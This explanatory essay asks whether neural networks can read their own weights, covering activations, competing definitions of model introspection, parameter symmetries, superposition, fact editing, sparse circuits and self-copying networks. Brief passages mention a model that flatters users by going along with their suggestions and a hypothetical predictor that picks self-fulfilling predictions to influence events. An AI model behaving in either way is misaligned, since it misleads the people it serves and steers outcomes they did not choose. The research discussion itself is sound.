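# Can a Neural Network Read Its Own Weights? The Limits of Self-Inspection in Deep Learning

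## What it would mean for a network to read itself

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and during training a separate algorithm adjusts them little by little, over many examples, until the network does its task well. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained to predict the next word of a text and have billions of weights, in some cases trillions.

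Anyone who has a network's file can print out every weight, but the printout explains very little because the numbers aren't labeled with what they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work internally, have to find this out slowly, by experiment. Language models can now write competently about most technical subjects, including neural networks, so an obvious alternative is to ask the network. Whether that could work depends on what information a network has about itself, which depends on how it runs.

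### Weights, activations and the forward pass

A small network might have two inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Hidden unit A multiplies the first input by 1 and the second by −1, then adds the results. Hidden unit B does the same with 0.5 and 2. Each hidden unit replaces a negative sum with zero and passes on any other sum unchanged (this is called ReLU). The output unit multiplies A's output by 4 and B's by −1, then adds the results. The network's weights are the six numbers 1, −1, 0.5, 2, 4 and −1.

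Given the input (2, 1), unit A computes 2 − 1 = 1, unit B computes 1 + 2 = 3, and the output is 4 − 3 = 1. Given (1, 2), A computes −1 and passes on 0, B passes on 4.5, and the output is −4.5. Each run from input to output is called a forward pass. The values the units pass on, 1 and 3 in the first run and 0 and 4.5 in the second, are called activations. They last only until the run ends, while the weights stay the same across runs. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the weights to a perfect map of a person's brain and the activations to readings from an electrode on every neuron.

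A network's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. In the standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call the parameters a network multiplies by "weights" and the ones it adds "biases." Most people call both "weights," and the distinction rarely matters here.

A language model is a much larger network with a layout called the transformer. Suppose its input is "So long and thanks for". The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one in a table learned in training. The original 2017 transformer used 512 numbers per token. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, or blocks, which may number 12, 96 or more. Each block adds something to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream.

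Each block contains two kinds of component. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the previous year's draft of the textbook, give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where the vector for "it" needs information from "chicken" before the model can interpret the word. The second, the feedforward layer, is the toy network with more units. In the original transformer, it takes in 512 numbers, has 2,048 hidden units and outputs 512 numbers. After the last block, another weight matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In the textbook's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program picks a token at random according to these probabilities and appends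 it to the text, and the computation repeats for the next token.

### A network uses its weights without seeing them

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) presents the transformer as pseudocode and lists each step's input separately from its parameters. In the lookup step, the input is the number of a token and the parameter is the table. In attention, the inputs are the vectors of the tokens and the parameters are the matrices that transform them. Most of what follows depends on this distinction between inputs and parameters.

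In the toy network's first run, the output unit receives a 1 and a 3, multiplies them by its weights, 4 and −1, adds the results, and emits a 1. It does not pass on the weights themselves. Weights of 1 and 0, or 7 and −2, would have produced the same output. If a further layer were added to write a report on the network, it would receive the 1, which is not enough to determine which pair of weights produced it.

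The same is true of a transformer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes the residual stream after any block as the initial vector plus every update that the attention and feedforward components have added so far. The residual stream is the components' only channel between layers or between token positions. The weights shape every term in this sum but are not terms in it. So when someone types "what do your weights look like?", the model applies its weights to the tokens of that question exactly as it would for a question about elephants.

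A few stored numbers do enter the stream directly. The first vector in the stream is a copy of a column of the lookup table, and biases are added to the stream. But these numbers enter as the meaning of a token or as an adjustment, mixed with everything else, and nothing marks them as weights.

The other qualification is that comparing a network's behaviour across runs reveals information about its weights. In the toy network's second run, the output unit received 0 and 4.5 and emitted −4.5, so its weight on B must be −1, and the first run then fixes its weight on A at 4. But working this out took some algebra and a record of the activations in both runs, and an outsider with the same record could have done it just as well.

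### Behaviour, activations, weights

A network could know at least three things about itself: how it behaves, what its current activations are, and what its weights are. Different experiments test for each, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. A person, for example, can know that they prefer tea to coffee without knowing anything about their neurons.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) provides a good example of the behavioural kind. The researchers further trained finished language models to choose on behalf of fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, has to pick one of two washing machines, each described by five attributes such as noise and price. A randomly generated formula determines his choice, and the training text never states it. In a fresh conversation, the researchers then ask the model to rate numerically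 how much Samsa cares about each attribute. The model succeeds if these numbers match the preferences the researchers infer from its own choices. They compare the numbers with the choices rather than the formula because training may not have instilled the formula perfectly, and a good self-description should then describe what the model actually learned. Because the formula is random, the model can't work out the answer from common sense about washing machines.

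Atkinson and colleagues used fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. They did it with adapters, also known as LoRA. An adapter leaves the original weights frozen and adds a small correction beside each weight matrix, made by multiplying two thin matrices together. Correcting each entry of a 512 by 512 matrix independently would take 262,144 new numbers, while an adapter of rank 8, the size they used, takes 8,192. Adapters will come up often because they hold everything that fine-tuning changed in a small set of numbers.

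Reporting on activations is a different matter. Researchers read them from outside by looking for features, which are properties of the input, such as the text being in capital letters. A network usually represents a feature as a direction in the space of its activations, and the more the activation vector points that way, the more strongly the feature is present. To detect a feature, researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and outputs yes or no based on the total. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a probe trained on a model's activations as it reads sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", with labels saying whether each sentence describes something unethical. The researchers use this probe to study the model, which does not use the probe itself.

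*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes what it would look like for the model to do the reading. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt to get a vector representing "all caps". He then added this vector to the model's residual stream during an unrelated conversation, a technique he calls concept injection, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. To succeed, the model must mention something like loudness or shouting when the vector is present and not when it is absent, and must do so before it has written anything that would reveal the concept.

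A network doesn't receive its own weights as input during the forward pass, so someone has to supply them, either by pasting the numbers into the prompt or by giving the model a file and the means to run code on it. Researchers have long used other programs to analyse the weights of trained networks. In 2026 they began giving weights to general-purpose language models that reason about them in words, an approach called weight-space programming. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), for instance, reading can mean looking at the weights of a small network and naming the game it plays. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model its own weights in a Python session, where it could inspect them, overwrite them and test the result.

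In a session like that, one copy of the weights does the reasoning and another is the material being reasoned about. The first copy stays fixed, and the edits take effect only in the test runs. Success could mean correctly describing what the network does from its weights, or making an edit that changes its behaviour as intended. A successful edit is weaker evidence because, as *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* points out, a model may find an edit that raises a score by searching, without understanding the numbers it changed. Fan and colleagues also let their model run itself and inspect its activations, so an edit that works in their setup may not come from reading weights alone. Weights are also hard for any reader to interpret, because networks store features in overlapping directions (superposition) and because hidden units can swap places without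 changing the output (permutation symmetry).

### What counts as introspection

Most people would call at least some of this introspection. In humans, the word suggests privileged access, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates with hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, while everyone else has to rely on your face, your words or a measurement. Definitions of introspection in language models differ mainly on whether it has to involve anything like this access.

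In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) note that some philosophers doubt that even humans introspect, since we may understand ourselves with the same theory of mind that we apply to other people. They therefore propose a lightweight definition: a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism, and if a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

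This is less permissive than it sounds. Comșa and Shanahan had Google's Gemini write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its answer included the claim that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. The whole description most likely came from the many human accounts of writing poetry in the training data, with no causal link to how the model produced this poem, so they reject it as introspection.

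Comșa and Shanahan accept one report about temperature as introspection. A model's temperature is a setting that makes its choice of the next token more or less random. If the four words from earlier were the whole vocabulary, "all" would come up 44% of the time at the normal setting of 1, 58% at 0.5 and 35% at 2. Whoever runs the model chooses the setting, which isn't one of the weights and isn't given to the model as input. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", observed that this was simple and factual, and correctly answered LOW. The temperature affected the style of the sentence and the style led to the answer, so the report counts as introspection by the lightweight definition.

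Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, say that it isn't. Imagine, they write, that an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. If he reads it and says correctly that he has a fever, his report is accurate and his fever caused it, but nobody would say that he introspected. Their own definition requires a process that yields information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process of equal or lower computational cost that is open to a third party. The elephant report fails this, since any other model could read the same sentence and make the same guess. (When Song and colleagues tried it, models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging one another's.)

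The definition has to take resources into account because an outsider with enough time and equipment can record every activation in a network. If it demanded information that no outsider could ever get, no network would pass. Song and colleagues want the model to get the information with fewer resources or more reliably than an outsider could, because otherwise one might as well use an external evaluator. They admit that this doesn't capture every intuition. A model with a shortcut to the value of one particular neuron would satisfy the definition, though hardly anyone would call that introspection, so they suggest that the definition could exclude such low-level states.

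Lindsey's definition has four criteria, none of which concerns how much computation the process takes. Three of them require a model's description of its internal state to be accurate, grounded and internally caused. A description is grounded if a different internal state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because it was trained to say so is accurate but not grounded. The requirement of an internal cause rules out a model that infers its state from text it has already written. The elephant report fails this requirement because the temperature influenced the answer through the sentence the model had written, whereas it fails Song and colleagues' definition for a different reason.

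The last criterion, which Lindsey calls metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. Suppose a researcher stimulates some neurons that push a model towards the word "love", and asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then makes it say "love". The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model did not register anything about its own state before producing the word. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. A push towards "love" does not by itself produce a "yes", so some further step must occur between the stimulation and the answer. He regards this as only indirect evidence and says he has not shown such representations directly.

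Singh and colleagues doubt that even this is enough. They distinguish ordinary programs, which use the values in memory, from reflective programs, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. A crude rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large would often answer Lindsey's question correctly without monitoring anything in the reflective sense. For introspection in the strong sense, they require both privileged access and a representation that is about the model's other representations. They think accuracy alone can never establish that a model has such a representation.

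Belinda Li of MIT takes an engineering approach in *Introspective Interpretability*, proposing to train models to explain themselves. A doctor whose diagnostic model suggests acid reflux could then ask it why, and if the model tends to go along with whatever the user suggests, it should say so. Li calls a model introspective if its explanations show "privileged, causal self-consistency" with its behaviour or mechanisms. Privileged means that a second model, with the same resources and access to the first one's inputs and outputs, does worse at explaining the first. Causal means that changes carry over in both directions. Training the model to flatter less should change its description of itself, and training it to say that it ignores users' suggestions should make it start to ignore them. None of the other definitions includes this second requirement, which makes sense if the aim is a model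 one can control by talking to it but is otherwise an odd thing to require of introspection.

Some philosophers would reject all of these. Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that introspection needs a lasting subject that has the states being introspected, and that current language models have no such subject. Most of the experiments measure whether a model's reports are useful to the people who read them, and this objection does not affect that.

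A model that reads its own weights from a file is in nearly the same position as the man with the thermometer. A correct report could well pass the lightweight test, because the weights determined the contents of the file and the file led to the report. It would fail Song and colleagues' test unless being the network in question somehow made the file easier to read, because otherwise an equally capable model with the same file could write the same report with the same amount of computation. Reading a file is the only route that gives a network all of its weights, but there the network has no obvious advantage over another model, which might be more skilled at reading weights.

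## Structural arguments: why the parameters carry no labels

The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could have explained what each of its many numbers meant, because an engineer had put each one there for a purpose. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts Deep Blue with a trained network, whose weights nobody chose. Even researchers who try to understand such networks mostly study activations, because it is easier to find out what a network is computing than why.

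The complaint that a network's weights are unreadable is much older than chatbots. *Reading Made-Up Minds* traces it from the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, where Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pressed a version of it, to Yudkowsky's remark 34 years later about "giant inscrutable matrices of floating-point numbers". The essay accepts only half of the complaint. A compiled program also looks like meaningless numbers, but nobody concludes that software is impossible to understand, because we know that someone wrote readable source code for it. A network never had source code. That may mean that nobody can write its weights by hand, but it doesn't mean that nobody can read them, since engineers who have lost an ordinary program's source code can turn to a decompiler. Whether anything similar could work for weights depends on why they have no labels.

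### Many lists of numbers, one function

Training adjusts a network's weights only to reduce its error. The model in the textbook example gave "all" a probability of 0.44. If "all" is the right next word, the standard measure of error is −ln 0.44, or 0.82, and it would fall to 0.69 if the probability rose to 0.5. For every weight, the training algorithm calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Nothing in this procedure ties a particular weight to a particular fact. The error depends on the weights only through the network's output, so two lists of weights that always produce the same output have the same error.

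Such lists are easy to construct. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units that computes

f(x) = 3·ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(2·x₂).

Unit A multiplies the first input by 1 and ignores the second. Unit B ignores the first input and multiplies the second, x₂, by 2. The output unit multiplies A by 3 and B by −1. Swapping the two units, along with their connections, changes the order of the terms in the sum but not the total. The factor of 2 can also move to the output unit without changing the total. Doubling a number before or after replacing negatives with zero gives the same result, so ReLU(2·x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₂). Unit B can therefore multiply x₂ by 1 if the output unit multiplies B by −2 instead of −1.

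| Version | Weights into A | Weights into B | Weights out of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 3, −1 |
| Units swapped | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | −1, 3 |
| Units swapped, factor moved | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | −2, 3 |

For the input (1, 2), all three versions give 3 − 4 = −1, and they give the same output as each other on every other input too. Yet the top and bottom rows differ in every position.

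The same holds for hidden layers of any size. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes the output of a hidden layer as a sum over its units, Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ). Here wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and bias of unit j, aⱼ holds its outgoing weights, and σ is a function such as ReLU. The order of a sum doesn't matter, so a layer with h units has h! = h × (h − 1) × … × 1 equivalent orderings, a property called permutation symmetry. That makes 2 orderings for the toy network, 3,628,800 for ten units, and a number with almost 5,900 digits for the 2,048 hidden units in one feedforward layer of the original transformer. With ReLU, one can also multiply wⱼ and bⱼ by any positive number and divide aⱼ by the same number without changing the output. This scaling symmetry gives a continuous range of equivalent lists.

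Reordering works whatever σ is, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out, while rescaling works for ReLU but not for functions such as sigmoid or tanh. Many training recipes also include a small penalty on large weights, which makes some scalings better than others but doesn't affect the ordering.

### The same numbers in a different world

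Suppose x₁ is the number of matches a football team has won and x₂ is the number of times it has broken the league's rules. Then f is the team's points total, with three points for a win and a two-point deduction for each offence. Now suppose x₁ is the number of cakes a café sold and x₂ is the number it threw away. Then f is the café's profit, if it makes 3 euros on each sale and loses 2 on each wasted cake. The weights are the same both times, so nobody could tell from them whether the network is about football or cakes.

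Language models have the same problem in principle. The lookup table identifies tokens only by number, and the vocabulary, which matches those numbers to words, is separate from the weights. Shuffling the vocabulary would turn the model's output into nonsense without changing any weights.

### One weight, many facts

Knowing what the inputs mean isn't enough either, because a typical hidden unit, or neuron, doesn't stand for anything in particular. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) describes neurons that activate in unpredictable patterns matching no human concept. One suspected cause is superposition, in which the network behaves roughly like a much larger network with few connections, squeezed into fewer units.

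Suppose a network has only two activations to represent three features: whether a text is in French, whether it is about football and whether it is in capitals. It can assign the features three directions spaced evenly around a circle: (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for football and (−0.5, −0.87) for capitals. An English text about football in ordinary type sets the activations to (−0.5, 0.87). To read off a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's two numbers, adds the results and applies ReLU. For football, the sum is 0.25 + 0.76, or about 1. For French and for capitals, it is about −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. Two activations can therefore represent three features, as long as the features rarely occur together. If the text is about football and also in capitals, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and each of those two features gives only 0.5.

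The first of the two activations is part of all three features. A weight that multiplies it therefore has an effect whenever the text is in French, about football or in capitals, so no single label fits that weight.

Researchers dispute how much of this happens in real language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the hidden units of feedforward layers are as sparse a set of features as those extracted with sparse autoencoders, which separate overlapping directions. If so, many units may not need such separation. But a label for a hidden unit does not label each of its weights, and each unit in the original transformer has about a thousand of them.

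### Finding and editing a fact

Each fact uses many weights, and each of those weights also serves other facts. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng and colleagues, 2022), illustrates this. The researchers located a fact by scrambling its subject in the prompt, then restoring the original activations in one place at a time to see where this brought back the right answer. They then edited the weights of a feedforward layer to change the fact.

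ROME treats a weight matrix as a memory that stores values under keys. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applied the method to a language model that isn't a transformer, explains it with the prompt "Emmanuel Macron is the President of". The key is the vector that enters the matrix, and the value is the vector that comes out, which leads the model to answer "France". To make the model answer "England", ROME computes a value that would produce that answer, then adds a correction to the matrix so that the same key gives that value.

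In a simplified version with two weights, suppose the key is (1, 2) and the output has to rise by 5. Adding 1 to the first weight and 2 to the second does this, since 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. For a key at right angles to this one, such as (2, −1), the output changes by 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0, so what the matrix stores under that key stays the same. Real keys have thousands of entries, so correcting one fact can mean changing nearly every weight in a matrix of a million or more, most of them by very little. If keys overlap, as superposition suggests they do, the edit also slightly changes the outputs for other facts.

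ROME changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023) argues that a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was. Even if the edit was made in the place a localisation method suggested, that place may not have been necessary or the best one, and edits may not work better in places the method points to more strongly. Hase and colleagues found that localisation results were of very little use for predicting which layer was best to edit. This makes sense because all layers add to the same residual stream, so a correction in one can outweigh what another contributed.

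Meng and some of the same colleagues soon extended ROME to make many edits at once. Finding out what a given part of the weights does is harder than checking whether changing it has the desired effect, and it required other methods.

### What the symmetries leave alone

Weights may still be interpretable despite these obstacles. *Reading Made-Up Minds* likens superposition to several sharp photographs on one negative, a kind of blur that one can undo. The symmetries are even less of an obstacle than they look. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that, unless a network has additional symmetries, its weights can often be reconstructed from the function it computes, both in theory and in practice, up to the order and scale of the hidden units. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which a deep network's function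 determines its weights to this extent.

For networks like these, then, only order and scale can vary, and neither affects what the network does. All three versions of the toy network have one unit that responds to x₂ and lowers the output, and a reader can find it by following the connections, wherever it is in the list. Because of symmetry, the fifth weight of the third layer doesn't mean the same thing in every network, but a reader can still work out what it does in a particular one.

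The names of the inputs have to come from outside the parameters, but for language models they are almost always available, because the vocabulary comes with the model. A reader can use it to find which vector in the lookup table and which final score belong to "elephant", then work inwards from both ends. Even without it, someone could probably reconstruct part of the vocabulary, because a language model has far more structure than the café network. Codebreakers solve a simple cipher in a similar way, from the frequencies of letters.

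### Networks that are easier to label

Gao and colleagues tried to avoid superposition by training transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A unit with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others. They then removed as many units as they could while keeping the model good at one simple task, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string in Python code. The remaining units and connections form a circuit. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that were equally good at predicting text.

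The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections, and the researchers could explain all of them. One unit in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another unit's output is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention component uses the first unit's output to find the opening mark, then copies the second unit's output to the end of the string, where the model has to choose the closing mark.

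Their explanation for brackets can be tested. It holds that the model tracks how deeply it is inside nested lists by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. If so, a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. It did, and similarly capable dense models made the same mistakes. This result is much better evidence for the explanation than a plausible interpretation of a diagram.

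Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, went further and tried to label single weights. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. One weight, for example, mattered when the current word was "import" or "from". They found reliable rules for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model.

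Those two models learned from different kinds of text. In a fairer comparison, between two models with the same architecture and training text, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. The rules could only refer to nearby tokens, so the method probably missed some weights that do have a clear role. But a rule for when a weight matters is only part of a label, because it does not describe what the weight contributes at those moments.

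According to Gao and colleagues, training a sparse model also takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an equally capable dense one, and they don't expect sparse models to catch up with the best dense models. Nearly all individual weights in the dense models people use still have no label.

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the main results but found that removing units can create a circuit that wasn't there before. For a nonsense task, in which "when leo went to the woods," must be followed by "is" and the same sentence about Rita by "when", he obtained a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. In another case, a unit that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names in the circuit. Drori blames the method of removing units rather than sparse training. But his results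 mean that a small, readable circuit that performs a task may not perform it the way the full network does.

### More than one correct explanation

To check a network's explanation of some part of itself, someone needs to know the right answer, and there may be several. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to try every possible circuit. They found that 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, 536 consistent readings of its units as logic gates such as AND and OR. This gives more than 45,000 explanations of one trivial function, most of them incompatible with one another.

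When the researchers increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

Language models perform many tasks, but they may still have more than one explanation for each. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-2 with a standard task in which the model must identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. After finding one circuit, they searched for another while penalising connections they had already used. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common, and both solved the task perfectly. Chen and colleagues argue that superposition makes such redundancy likely. But they also tested circuits with everything else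 switched off, and Drori's work shows that a nonsense circuit can pass this kind of test. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also reports signs that circuits are not unique in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked small language models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* that requires going from the film to Simba, then from Simba to the villain, Scar. He then overwrote the activations of 12 units with those they have when the question asks for the main character, leaving the rest of the network running. This often changed the answer from Scar to Simba, and Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units to see which were responsible. Across three models, overwriting all 12 changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no units in common could each change the answer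 alone. This was much more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was low (13 of 15 cases) than when it was high (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cutoff between low and high after seeing some of the results.

The results also depend on how finely the network is divided. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components consisted largely of the same feedforward blocks for every task, which makes them poor explanations of any one task. Circuits made of individual neurons differed between tasks, but also between examples of the same task.

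One response is to make the test stricter. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model into simple pieces. Each piece, like a ROME edit, responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. They trained the pieces so that only a few matter for any given token. The rest must be removable in any combination without damage, and an adversarial search looks for combinations that break this rule. This prevents two important pieces from being judged dispensable because their effects cancel out and removing both looks harmless.

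The decomposition produced about 10,000 active pieces, many of which have a recognisable role. The model uses 205 of them per token on average. The researchers used the pieces to change by hand how the model predicts emotions. The decomposition is still rough. When only the pieces that matter for each token are switched on, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 12% of its training, and a longer adversarial search still breaks the decomposition.

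Weights can also be split up in many ways. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) narrow the options by requiring each piece to read or write a feature that appears in the activations. They applied this to Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. Like the other methods that have labelled weights in language models, theirs involves running the model on text, so someone who has only the file and can't run it can't use any of these methods.

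### Would a predictor recognise itself?

These difficulties face any reader of the weights, but a network might still have an advantage in reading its own. An early argument about this took place on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research discussions, in the comments on John_Maxwell's post *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019). The Predict-O-Matic is an imaginary machine from a story by Abram Demski that predicts whatever people ask it to. The worry was that such a machine might recognise itself in its model of the world and start choosing predictions that come true because it makes them.

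Maxwell thought a network was unlikely to understand its own workings without special code. He argued that if the training data describes the network, it will treat that description like information about anything else. A network doesn't automatically know how it works, just as humans don't automatically understand neuroscience.

Evan Hubinger disagreed. He said training tends to favour simple solutions, and a network that has to predict its own behaviour would store the same information twice if it kept a model of itself separate from the machinery that makes its predictions. Using that machinery for both would be simpler. Lukas Finnveden thought the answer depended on the training. He expected Maxwell to be right if the set of examples was fixed. But if the network's predictions influence the events it is then scored on, he thought training would favour versions that account for that influence.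 Maxwell replied that he had not had that kind of training in mind.

To show how little a network knows about itself, Maxwell proposed hiding some of the weights in a layer and asking the network to predict them from the others. He expected it to do terribly, since nobody had trained it for that. Hubinger accepted this but didn't think it mattered. He replied that a network may not understand its own weights, but it does understand its own process of prediction, and so its output. Running that process would help a network predict what it will say, but wouldn't give it any information about its weights.

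## Theoretical limits: size, self-reference and computing cost

Computer scientists long ago found a way around two apparent logical obstacles to a network containing a full description of itself. The first is that the description would be part of the network, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. The second is that a finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself plus anything else, because a part is always shorter than the whole.

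### Programs that print themselves

A quine is a program that prints its own source code. Douglas Hofstadter named it after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. The same trick works in English:

*Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."*

Anyone who follows this instruction reproduces it exactly. The quoted half is a copy of only the other half, but the person writes it twice, once without quotation marks and once with them. *Neural Network Quine* (Chang and Lipson, 2018) gives a two-line Python version that stores a template with a gap in it, then prints the template with a copy of itself in the gap.

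John von Neumann used the same idea in the 1940s to design a machine that builds copies of itself, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) explain in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. The machine carries a blueprint of all its machinery, but not of the blueprint itself. One component reads the blueprint and builds the machinery. Another copies the blueprint without interpreting it, and the new machine gets the copy.

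The general result is Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any computable function f that turns programs into programs, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). If f turns a program into one that prints the number of letters in the original, then e prints the number of letters in itself. If f's output instead simulates the original for a thousand steps, e simulates itself for a thousand steps. Nigel Cutland called this last kind of program "introspection".

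Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that some programs can obtain their own text, so self-description is not impossible in general, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a particular trained network can do it. A program that has its own text also doesn't necessarily understand it. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever print the word "elephant". This limit doesn't apply to networks, because a forward pass always ends after a fixed number of steps and a language model has a finite number of possible prompts, so someone could in principle try them all. The obstacles for networks are their size and the amount of computation needed.

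### A network that outputs its own weights

A network can't output all its weights at once because it has more weights than outputs. A layer with m inputs and n outputs has m × n weights but produces only n numbers. In the original transformer, the second matrix of each feedforward layer has 2,048 × 512 weights, or about a million, but produces only 512 numbers.

Chang and Lipson got around this by having their network output one weight at a time. The network takes a weight's position as input and returns an estimate of that weight. It has a separate input for every position, with the chosen position's input set to 1 and the rest set to 0. The position can't be given as an ordinary number such as 4,017, because a network's output changes only gradually with its input, while neighbouring weights may be very different.

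This brings the counting problem back at the input. The network has 20,100 trained weights and needs one input for each. Connecting these inputs to 100 units takes a matrix of about two million numbers, far more than the inputs can identify. Chang and Lipson filled this matrix with random numbers, never trained it and excluded it from what the network had to reproduce, so the network is a quine only if one accepts that exclusion.

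Chang and Lipson measured success by summing the squared errors on all the weights. Training was awkward because every adjustment to the weights also changed the values the network had to predict. The total squared error started at 90.16, and 100 rounds of ordinary training reduced it to 32.10. They did much better when they also replaced the weights with the network's estimates after each round. Ten rounds of this reduced the total to 0.86, and the estimates were then off by 0.0065 on average.

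A network whose weights are all zero copies itself perfectly, since it always outputs zero. Overwriting the weights without training in between quickly led to this useless solution. The best network had weights of ordinary size, so it had not collapsed to zero, though smaller weights may explain some of the improvement.

Self-copying also interfered with other tasks. Chang and Lipson trained a slightly larger version both to copy itself and to recognise handwritten digits. It got 90.41% of the digits right, compared with 96.33% for an identical network trained only to recognise digits. It wasn't copying itself well by then, because after the first few rounds, training improved digit recognition at the expense of copying. One likely reason is that perfect copying imposes one condition for every weight, which generally leaves no freedom to adapt the weights to anything else.

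The quine is a very limited form of self-inspection. Like a lookup table, it gives the value of weight 4,017 without any information about what the weight does, and this would be true even if it reproduced every weight perfectly.

### Networks with access to their weights

A network could look up its weights instead of memorising them. In 1993, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an "introspective" recurrent network that does this. A recurrent network runs in steps and feeds its activations from each step into the next. At every step, some of the network's outputs give the address of one of its weights, and it then receives that weight's value through a special input. Other outputs give the address of a weight to change and the amount to change it by, so the network could, in principle, learn its own way of learning.

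In *Dataflow Matrix Machines as a Model of Computations with Linear Streams*, Bukatin and Anthony (2017) consider networks like this fragile because they have to encode row and column numbers in their activations. In Bukatin and Anthony's own design, units can pass whole matrices to one another. One unit, Self, outputs a matrix that the network then uses as its weights. Other units can take this matrix as input, copy parts of it and send changes back to Self.

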